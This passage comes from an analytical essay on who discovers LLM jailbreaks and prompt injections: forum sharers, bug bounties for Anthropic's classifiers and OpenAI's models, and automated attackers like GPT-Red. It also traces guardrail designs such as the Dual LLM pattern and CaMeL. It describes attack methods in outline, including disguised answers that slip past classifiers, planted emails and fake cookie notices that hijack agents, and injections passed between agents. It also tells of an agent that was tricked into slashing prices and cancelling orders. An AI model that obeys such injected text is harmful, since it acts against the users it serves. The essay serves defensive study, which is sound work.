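The interviews are better evidence than the forum data that developers learned from outsiders. A member of a professional red team said the team had first tried a framework from academic research, then went "back to square one" and copied what Twitter users were doing. Inie and colleagues add that collections kept by a few prolific posters became a resource for model developers. But those collections are poor evidence of who found what. One interviewee, who had published a well-known list of examples, insisted that most were other people's work.

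Later studies cover a wider group of people. In the summer of 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About 28% had tried jailbreaking, broadly defined as trying to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. Entertainment, testing the limits and wanting particular information were about equally common reasons. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. For people like these, the refusal was the problem, and a stronger safeguard could make it worse.

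Motives also depend on the product. In *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built 609 test prompts from Korean forum posts of conversations in which people tested a social chatbot or played games with it. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) discusses people who try to jailbreak suspicious social-media accounts to expose them as bots. These people want the attack to work because it protects them from deception, and the bot's operator is the one with a reason to fix it.

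These differences affect how to classify the sharers. People who attack a model only out of curiosity count as outside researchers, and people who want a refused answer for a story or a piece of work count as users. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed count as outside researchers, while Grosse and Ebert's respondents include both. Shen and colleagues' 803 accounts could belong to either group, because an account name doesn't show its owner's motive.

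### Are the sharers lead users?

Like lead users, people who share jailbreaks are early and have something that others soon want. The evidence for this demand comes from *WildChat*, for which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the conversations. They collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, and found that many of the jailbreaks in them were exact copies of ones circulating online. The seven most prominent appeared nearly 10,000 times, and 531 people used the most widely adopted one.

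Lead users also expect to gain a great deal from a solution, but none of these studies measured that expectation. Persistence is a poor measure of it, since someone may post for 100 days because it is fun. The one-time posters together also contributed more than twice as many jailbreaks as the 28 persistent accounts, whereas one might expect lead users to dominate the record.

A larger difference is that the circuit-board firms that built their own design software had working systems a supplier could copy, whereas a jailbreak only shows a developer what to block. The developer still has to work out how to block it without refusing harmless requests. The sharers therefore did a good deal to discover weaknesses in 2023 but, as far as these records show, very little to design fixes.

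### What conversation logs add

Unlike forums, logs of real conversations include people who never post. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used a language model to identify the tactics in 16,854 harmful prompts from WildChat and a similar collection. It found 5,688 distinct tactics, compared with 510 in 666 jailbreaks that people had shared publicly. The gap suggests that public lists leave out much of what people try. It doesn't mean that ordinary users are more inventive than forum posters, because the logs supplied 25 times as many prompts.

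*JailbreakHunter* (2024) notes that anonymous public chat services attract a higher rate of jailbreak attempts than commercial ones. WildChat required no account, so its logs probably overstate how common jailbreaking is.

It is hard to tell whether jailbreaks have become more sophisticated since 2023. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) assembled 2.2 million conversations and analysed a sample of about 104,000. They found that jailbreak attempts were barely more complex than ordinary chat and did not grow more complex over time, while the models' replies became less toxic. They conclude that there may be a practical limit to how complex a jailbreak people can devise by hand.

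That conclusion is doubtful because Creo and colleagues counted any toxic message as a jailbreak attempt, whatever its author intended. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's filter flagged were sexual, and a crude request is not necessarily an attempt to defeat a safeguard. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) found only 54 general-purpose jailbreaks among about 1,200 WildChat prompts that had drawn a harmful reply from a test model. The trend over time also rests on WildChat alone, which stops in spring 2024.

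Piet and colleagues found gradual change instead. They trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and tested it on later ones without retraining it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, so newer jailbreaks differed somewhat from older ones. However, they simulated most of their examples by sampling at random from a jailbreak website, giving more weight to jailbreaks with more votes, so the result partly reflects changes in popularity.

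In the logs, Zhao and colleagues saw toxic replies fall sharply after OpenAI updated its model in June 2023, apparently to the version that Shen and colleagues tested. Yet the 55 shared jailbreaks worked almost as well on that version as on its predecessor. The update seems to have made the model safer in ordinary conversation months before OpenAI dealt with the jailbreaks posted on public forums.

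### Why forums cannot give the users' share

Forum posts alone can't show what share of jailbreaks users discover, because that share also depends on how many the developer's testers find in private. Suppose forum users post 1,000 jailbreaks in a year. If the testers find another 200, users account for 83% of discoveries. If the testers find 9,000, the users' share is 10%. The forums look the same in both cases, and adding more forums to the data would not reveal the testers' count, which is held inside the company.

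Forums mostly contain the jailbreaks that developers missed, which biases the record toward users. When testers find a jailbreak before release and the developer blocks it, nobody can later post it as a working discovery. Even if a developer caught 99% of jailbreaks in advance, users would still get credit for nearly all the public ones. Most bug bounty reports are missing too, often because of confidentiality terms.

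Other errors push the figure the other way. The public records omit people who keep a jailbreak to themselves or share it only in a closed group. Some forum accounts may also belong to developers' employees. Inie and colleagues' interviewees included employees of Microsoft and Google, and a post by one of them would look like any other. These errors may not cancel out, so even the direction of the overall bias is uncertain.

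A collection from different sources can give the opposite impression. The 28 jailbreaks used in an experiment at Anthropic (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*) came from bounty submissions, government testers and academic papers rather than forums.

The labels on public jailbreaks are also unreliable. Piet and colleagues rechecked 2,674 distinct prompts from Shen and colleagues' published dataset, which had grown beyond its original 1,405, and found that only about a third were general-purpose jailbreaks. They set aside 1,036 prompts from FlowGPT as single-purpose, many of them written to produce explicit stories. The late rise of websites as a source of jailbreaks may therefore be partly due to these single-purpose prompts.

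No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to establish who first found each jailbreak, and researchers still rely on the 2023 data. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (October 2026) describes jailbreak sharing by citing the 131 "communities", which readers could easily mistake for 131 groups of people.

### A record that would answer the question

Piet and colleagues argue that developers' own traffic would be the most accurate source for tracking jailbreaks, but privacy restrictions keep it from researchers. A developer could search that traffic for the earliest use of a known jailbreak, which might come well before the first public post. It would then have to combine what it found with its testers' findings, bounty reports, government tests and published papers.

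The combined record would need one entry for each distinct jailbreak, with the date each party found it, the finder's role, and the dates the developer learned of it and fixed it. It would need a date for every party because two people can find the same jailbreak independently, and because a developer, like the suppliers of library catalogues, may already know about a problem when an outsider reveals it.

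As with the Git scripts, the result would depend on what counts as one discovery. Shen and colleagues' data contain 1,405 discoveries if every text counts and 131 if every cluster does. An outside auditor with access to the files could apply a single rule to everyone's findings and publish the totals without releasing any jailbreaks. The users' share would be the number of entries a user found first divided by the total number of entries, including those the developer fixed before release.

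## Bug bounties and tests that pit people against automated attackers

Forum posts don't cover what people find in private, but developers have published some of the private testing they pay for. OpenAI has hired or invited outsiders to attack its major models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Developers also attack their own systems, increasingly with AI models trained to do so. In both cases, the developer usually chooses the target, the rules and what to publish.

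### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented bounties tested Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks used to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers are separate models that monitor a conversation with Claude and block it if it breaks a written set of rules, called the "constitution". The first design used one classifier for the user's messages and another for Claude's answers.

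Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests by outsiders. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype that guarded the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions it had given them, but nobody found one.

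The prototype was unusually hard to jailbreak because it refused too many questions, including harmless ones. It was also expensive to run, so Anthropic revised it. The revised version raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%. When Anthropic tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when Claude had no classifiers.

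The second test was open to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and apparently used the revised version. Its eight questions were all about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 exchanges with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody got through all eight questions, and then four entrants did. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid the four a total of $55,000.

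The second test was easier in several ways, so the two results don't show that the revised classifiers were weaker. It had fewer questions and more attackers, and an automated grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in ordinary use it could have responded to the attacks it saw. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later described this work as a bounty in which people found one universal jailbreak, which is true of the public week but not of the two-month test.

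Bounties are cheap for the developer. The $55,000 came to about $15 per hour of attack, and nearly all the participants earned nothing. Salia Asanova, one of the two people who found the universal jailbreak, praised the "high return on investment" in HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. HackerOne sells bounty programmes, so it has reason to publicise that view, but the low hourly cost supports it.

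### How the attacks changed the design

Some of the successful attackers got Claude to disguise its answers so that the classifier that checked only answers would not flag them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of two kinds of attack that defeated the original design. The other kind hid the question from the classifier that checked incoming messages. Both worked because neither classifier checked the whole conversation.

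Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the question. It was harder to get past but needed 50% more computing. They next put a lighter classifier in front of it, which checked every exchange and passed on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, described in January 2026, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the activity inside Claude as it writes. Claude produces that activity anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra computing. Anthropic puts the extra computing for the whole system at about 1%.

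Paid attackers tested four interim versions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
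| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Probe first, then a stronger check | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The redesign probably made jailbreaks rarer. The three later versions together had 8 high-risk flaws in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate. The evidence that the final version is safer than the one before it is much weaker. The final version had one flaw in 198,000 attempts, while the previous version's rate would produce 1.7 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

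The conditions also changed between versions. For the last two versions, Anthropic replaced half the questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and moved more of the money towards universal jailbreaks. The versions also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, at least between the first two.

A zero in the last column means only that nobody in the bounty succeeded. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third version, with a lot of effort and some automated tools. The bounty result therefore understated what skilled attackers could do.

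Outsiders probably deserve much of the credit for discovering the two kinds of attack. Cunningham and colleagues say the attacks emerged from further testing but don't say who found them, and the testers included two Anthropic employees as well as bounty hunters and British and American government institutes. But the winning methods in the public test of February 2025 already included disguised answers.

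Anthropic did most of the design work, though outsiders supplied some of the material for it. The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work had not been used to train the classifiers, which implies that other attackers' work had been. Only Anthropic or someone it gave access to could have built the probe, because nobody else can see Claude's internal activity. The probe also did much to reduce the computation the defence needs, making it practical to run on every conversation. Bounty hunters can show that a classifier fails, but they can't reduce the computation it needs.

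### Bounties under confidentiality agreements

After the public test, Anthropic returned to private testing. In May 2025 it invited experienced testers to attack unreleased classifiers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $25,000 (Anthropic, 2025). When that programme ended, it moved the testers to Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that people had come across on social media and forums. Some publicly posted jailbreaks can therefore reach the developer, though the person who reports one may not have discovered it.

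OpenAI's bounties for biological risks began in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September, when GPT-5 was already in use. It offered $25,000 to the first participant to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, each from a fresh chat and without triggering OpenAI's moderation. The first team to do so with several prompts would earn $10,000. OpenAI chose participants from a vetted list and from applicants with relevant experience. All of them had to sign an agreement to keep their prompts, the model's answers and any findings confidential.

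Another round covered GPT-5.5. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the bounty into a standing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants can now join at any time, but they still sign a confidentiality agreement.

OpenAI does not say in any of these announcements how many people took part in earlier rounds or whether anyone won. The higher reward can't stand in for those results, because it might mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that OpenAI worries more about each one as its models' knowledge of biology grows. Anthropic's top reward also rose, from $15,000 in its first test to $35,000 in its most recent ones, and its published results do suggest that its systems have become harder to jailbreak.

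Developers have an obvious reason to keep a finding secret when it is a way to get help with a biological weapon, but secrecy also keeps other developers from learning about weaknesses their own models may have. The best evidence on how often different developers' models share weaknesses comes from a prompt injection contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the attacks best of the 13 models. The researchers took 44 attacks that had succeeded against it and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Biology jailbreaks might not transfer as well, but if they do, a flaw reported in confidence to one developer often exists in its competitors' models too.

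The contest's organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the British and American government institutes everything. They published only 95 attacks, which had worked on an openly available model called Qwen but on none of the closed models.

### What OpenAI's public bounty excludes

The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March comes closer to the failures that deployers and users encounter. It pays for reports of prompt injections that hijack someone's agent or leak their data. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's own confidential information and ways around account restrictions. Under an open-ended category, a report can qualify if one of OpenAI's agents does something that could plausibly cause material harm. A user whose agent deleted a project might have a claim, even without an attack.

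OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope and refers people who find them to its private programmes. It also excludes ways of getting round its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety, such as making the model swear.

To qualify for OpenAI's bug bounty, a prompt injection has to work at least half the time. This threshold keeps staff from spending time on flukes, but it excludes some attacks that could do a lot of damage. An injection that works one time in twenty would not qualify, yet an attacker who emailed it to 10,000 people's agents could expect to hijack 500 of them.

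OpenAI may pay for a report of a flaw outside the listed categories if the report shows a direct path to harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition favours problems with a simple remedy. An agent's general tendency to overstep is harder to fix in one step, so someone who documented it carefully could still go unpaid.

### An attacker trained to break into a browser

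Companies that wanted to find flaws without outsiders used to have employees look for them, and automated attackers were not much help. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported that automated attackers tended either to repeat known attacks or to produce new ones that didn't work.

By December 2025 OpenAI had built a better automated attacker to test Atlas, its web browser, which contains an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the attacker found kinds of attack that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

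OpenAI fixed the problem quickly because it controlled every stage and no one outside the company had to persuade it that the problem was real. It trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the update to all Atlas users.

OpenAI does not say how many new kinds of attack there were, or how many attacks people had found that the automated attacker missed. The second number matters as much as the first. If people found 50 flaws and the automated attacker found 100, with 25 on both lists, the attacker found twice as many but missed half of the people's. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. If the attacker caught about half of all flaws, as it did with the people's 50, there are around 200, of which 75 remain undiscovered. The true total would probably be higher, since people and automated attackers both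 tend to find the easy ones. A developer could publish these three counts without revealing any of the attacks.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a more general attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training it by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models improve by competing with each other.

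In each round, a defender gets an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code. The attacker gets a goal, such as making the defender leak private data, and one place where it may write, such as a single web page or email. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. When it submits a final version, automatic checks reject anything a real attacker could not have done. The defender then carries out its task with the attack in place.

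The attacker earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and still finishing the task, so it can't win by refusing to do anything. Training then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely in both, and the next round begins. As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another.

Wallace and colleagues used many defenders because an attacker that faced only one tended to settle on a narrow range of tricks. They trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computing as the company uses for the same stage of training its main models. They call this training run the largest documented for safety.

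The attacker also had information that outsiders don't. It could sometimes see everything the defender did in response to an attack, and often the probability of each word in the response. The Atlas attacker could also read the browser agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. An attacker can use this kind of information to tell when a failed attempt came close.

Self-play also makes finding attacks a larger part of fixing them. One jailbreak from a forum does little to help a developer design a fix, but a developer who can train a model on attacks mostly needs a large and varied supply of them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says a main reason to automate the work is that people find good attacks but can't produce enough of them to train on.

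### The comparison with people

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, an automated attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.1, an older model, in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios came from a prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Gray Swan, a security company, ran the contest in late 2025 with sponsorship from AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute. 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, for a prize pool of $40,000.

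It isn't clear what the 13% measures. In the contest, people broke Claude Opus 4.5 in the fewest scenarios, 13 of 37, or 35%. They must therefore have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of the scenarios where they could attack it, so the 13% can't be that share. The 13% also can't be the success rate of all attempts on GPT-5.1, because that rate was no higher than 8.5% for any model. OpenAI may have counted only certain attacks or used a different selection of scenarios.

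The choice of measure could change the result a great deal, because a group can succeed much more often than its average member. If a single attack works 13% of the time and ten people try independent attacks, there is about a 75% chance that at least one works.

The two sides also put in very unequal effort. GPT-5.1 joined the contest late and received fewer attempts than any other model. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't study GPT-5.1 specifically, whereas GPT-Red had trained on other models in the same family. A share of a $40,000 prize pool is a small incentive compared with the cost of a large training run.

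Another result in Wallace and colleagues' paper helps explain the gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it could not test its attacks on the target. When it could test them, its success rate rose substantially, though GPT-Red's was still higher. Part of GPT-Red's lead therefore comes from practising repeatedly on the target, not from skill at thinking up attacks. The people in the contest could practise too, but only as fast as they could type. Giving them software to run and vary their attacks might narrow the gap. The experts who broke Anthropic's third version had such tools.

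Training still made a difference of its own. In a separate test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same tools on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

The contest also suited a machine because the organisers fixed the scenario, the harmful action and the place where the attack would go, leaving participants to write the text. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that GPT-Red does not outperform people in every respect, since people may think of situations or kinds of attack that it does not generate. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* (2026) adds that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over a long conversation, and that human testers still catch things it misses.

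OpenAI's claim that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack, "Fake Chain-of-Thought", is doubtful for a different reason. Dziemian and colleagues use the same name for the most successful of the 27 strategies they identified in the human contest, where it appeared in nearly 14,000 attempts. The two may not be identical, since a language model helped to sort the contest's attacks into strategies, and one name can cover several techniques. Wallace and colleagues maintain that the attack was new when GPT-Red found it, and mention another research group that found it at about the same time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't date the discovery, so it is impossible to say who was first. It is quite possible that hundreds of amateurs and GPT-Red arrived at much the same idea within months of each other.

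### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, in which the attack comes in the user's own message, GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier. Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks had succeeded against GPT-5.1 at rates as high as 95% or more, but they worked on GPT-5.6 less than 10% of the time. OpenAI also reports that the model kept its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests.

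GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 only 0.05% of the time. This figure is the least informative about other attackers, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. For harder tests, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and they kept some whole kinds of task out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks on these tests, which is a real improvement, but many attacks still succeeded.

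GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack in the contest's collection. One attack appeared to succeed, but that was a marking error. However, people wrote those attacks in 2025 for older models, and they would write different ones if they could study GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the contest's scenarios, slightly under 4% of its attempts succeeded.

The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that a rate this low is less reassuring than it sounds because attackers can try hundreds or thousands of times. At 3.8% per attempt, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, many attempts would resemble one another and fail together, so the real figure is probably lower. The test also left out deployers' safeguards around the model.

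All these results come from OpenAI, which trained the attacker and the defender, chose most of the tests and sells the product. Anthropic is in the same position with the figures for its classifiers. Both companies' results deserve to be taken fairly seriously, partly because they published details that weaken their own case, including the footnotes about outside experts and about what people might still do better. But outsiders can't run GPT-Red to check how it compares with people, because OpenAI keeps it in-house to prevent criminals from using it.

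### Whose problems these tests cover

Most people who enter these contests are outside researchers, not deployers or ordinary users. Bounty programmes recruit them for their experience in security or in attacking models.

Most of the activity also comes from a small group. In the prompt injection contest, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Five families of attacks worked, with small changes, across several models and scenarios, and four people wrote all the attacks in four of those families. On the 2023 forums, by contrast, people who posted only once supplied more jailbreaks than persistent posters did. Money and a scoreboard seem to concentrate effort among specialists, who are persistent like lead users but do not have the same needs.

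The developer or organiser also starts these tests by listing things that must not happen, and attackers then show how to make them happen. This works well for finding holes in a known defence, but poorly for discovering harms that nobody has thought of. None of these contests would have revealed an agent that deletes a programmer's uncommitted work while trying to be helpful, because that harm involves no attacker.

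Automated attackers can find new dangers in the settings they train in. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves from one agent to another (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI had seen these attacks only in simulations. It plans to train future models to resist them. Outside commentators also advised companies to limit which of their agents can send messages or change files. In this case a developer discovered the problem, and deployers could carry out part of the remedy.

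Deployers should have the advantage with local failures, since they know their own systems. One of OpenAI's experiments suggests that an automated attacker can reduce that advantage. An AI agent called Vendy, built by another firm, Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. The attacker, GPT-Red, got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were in testing in July 2026.

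GPT-Red could do this because OpenAI had given it a description of Vendy and a close simulation to practise on. Such sticky information usually stays with the deployer, but here somebody had already done the work of transferring it. OpenAI has no such simulation for most of its customers' systems, and the customers can't use GPT-Red. A bank that wanted the same test for its own assistant would have to build a simulation and then hire people to attack it or find another automated attacker, such as Gray Swan's Shade.

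## Case histories of guardrail designs

People who win bounties seldom build the defence that follows. We can find out who does by tracing particular designs from the first description of the idea to the first working version, the first adoption by a developer, and current use. The record is clearest for prompt injection, because programmers have argued about it in public since 2022.

### How prompt injection got its name

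In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, ignoring its instructions. In one, GPT-3 was told to translate a text into French, but the text contained an order to ignore that request, and GPT-3 followed the order. A day later the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He took it from SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form and poorly written software runs it. Both attacks work because a program joins trusted instructions and untrusted text into one string.

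In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), Willison says that he named the flaw but did not discover it, and he calls himself "a total opportunist" about naming things. An article in *The Economist*, which he quotes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, says that he "and others" coined the name independently.

Preamble, an AI security start-up, has an earlier claim to the discovery. *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) says that the company reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and got an acknowledgement within half an hour. Preamble published the report on 22 September, ten days after Willison's post. Programmers building on GPT-3 could not act on a private report, and most probably learned of the danger from Goodside and Willison.

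Preamble and Willison hoped to gain in different ways. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* reports that the company filed for patents on ways to reduce the danger, which makes it a supplier. Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he wanted to build software on these models and be confident he could secure it before shipping it, so he was a user. However, he also accepts paid sponsorship, so an audience is worth money to him.

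Willison's first proposed remedy also came from databases. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, and he wanted OpenAI to accept instructions and data as separate inputs. A reader replied that one of OpenAI's models already did, and that attacks on it still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought separating the two would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the language models of the time.

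### Splitting the work between two models

Willison's next proposal changed the software around the models, not the models themselves. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) describes an assistant made of two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, for example to send email. The quarantined model reads anything a stranger might have written and has no tools.

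Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email and store it as VAR1, then a command to summarize VAR1. The controller gets the summary from the quarantined model and stores it as VAR2. The privileged model then sends a command to display VAR2. The privileged model handles only the labels, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches the model that could carry it out. The quarantined model's output may go to the privileged model only if software can check it, for instance when the answer has to be one of a few fixed categories.

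Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets a stranger's text through undoes the protection. The design also doesn't protect users who paste a stranger's text into their own request, because the privileged model trusts whatever the user types. Willison described the underlying problem as a "confused deputy", the established term in computer security for a program that a less trusted program tricks into misusing its authority.

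Willison published only a sketch, and the best-known working version, CaMeL, came from Google DeepMind two years later. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he explains that the DeepMind researchers had found a flaw in his design. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so someone who can write in the notes may get it to return a different address. The privileged model's plan stays the same, but the document goes to the attacker.

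CaMeL addresses this by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Bob's address came from the notes, so it counts as untrusted. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy, such as a rule that the recipient must be someone the user already trusts. If the address fails the check, the interpreter can prompt the user to approve it.

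This tracking is much older than language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, traces it to work by Denning and Denning in 1977 and by Goguen and Meseguer in 1982.

Who gets credit for the two-model design depends on the rule used to assign it. Under von Hippel's rule, credit goes to CaMeL's researchers, who made the idea useful, and Willison's post counts as a partial step. It is a little uncertain whether CaMeL was the first working version. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) cites several related isolation systems from 2024, and a company could have built one without telling anyone.

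CaMeL's researchers are also hard to classify simply as developers. The design-patterns paper, released two months later, lists CaMeL's lead author, Edoardo Debenedetti, as a member of ETH Zurich, a university.

A deployer could have built the two-model design, since it needs no access to a model's internals. The best-known version came from a developer's research group. This fits von Hippel's argument about expected profit, because prompt injection threatens nearly everyone who connects a model to email or the web.

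### What CaMeL guarantees, and the price

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan. Even a very good filter for suspicious text cannot guarantee this. Willison rejects filters for that reason, writing that "99% is a failing grade" in security.

CaMeL places part of the burden on users. The paper acknowledges that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that people who see too many approval requests start agreeing to everything. But the design can also help protect users' privacy. Because the privileged model sees only the request, a user could rent a powerful model for planning and keep private documents on a smaller model at home.

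Planning in advance is also hard when the agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write instructions for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on an earlier benchmark where agents used tools such as email and a calendar. Roughly half of each plan went unused in a given run. With the protection in place, the agents kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance, although some small open models did up to 19% better than before.

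The guarantee also covers less when an agent works through a screen. In one of Foerster and colleagues' attacks, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan allowed for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site while still following the plan. Policies are little help against this because "click here" could mean almost anything, so software can't check it the way it can check "send this file to that address."

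Another weakness appears when agents work in teams. Willison had warned in 2023 against feeding one model's output into another's instructions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team that did this, although every agent ran CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. The coordinator got the records from a database agent and put the summary into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated those instructions as trusted, including an order that someone had hidden in the database, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well as the colleague.

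Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the new arrangement. The small difference between the last two figures matters because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it, as the researchers did. The new arrangement made agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. If that trend continues, the loss will shrink as models improve, even if the guarantee itself stays the same.

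Most of the people who found these limits work at universities, and both papers have an author at the company AI Sequrity. Deployers seem to have played little part at this stage, perhaps because few were running CaMeL.

### Narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current language models. They recommend building agents that can do less. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six design patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

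| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, because only listed actions are possible |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a simple answer, such as yes or no | Get a document wrongly classified |
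| Two models | A model without tools handles untrusted text, and the planning model sees only labels | Change the values behind the labels |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change the content the program handles, unless a policy stops it |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's wording before the agent writes its reply | Influence the step before the deletion |

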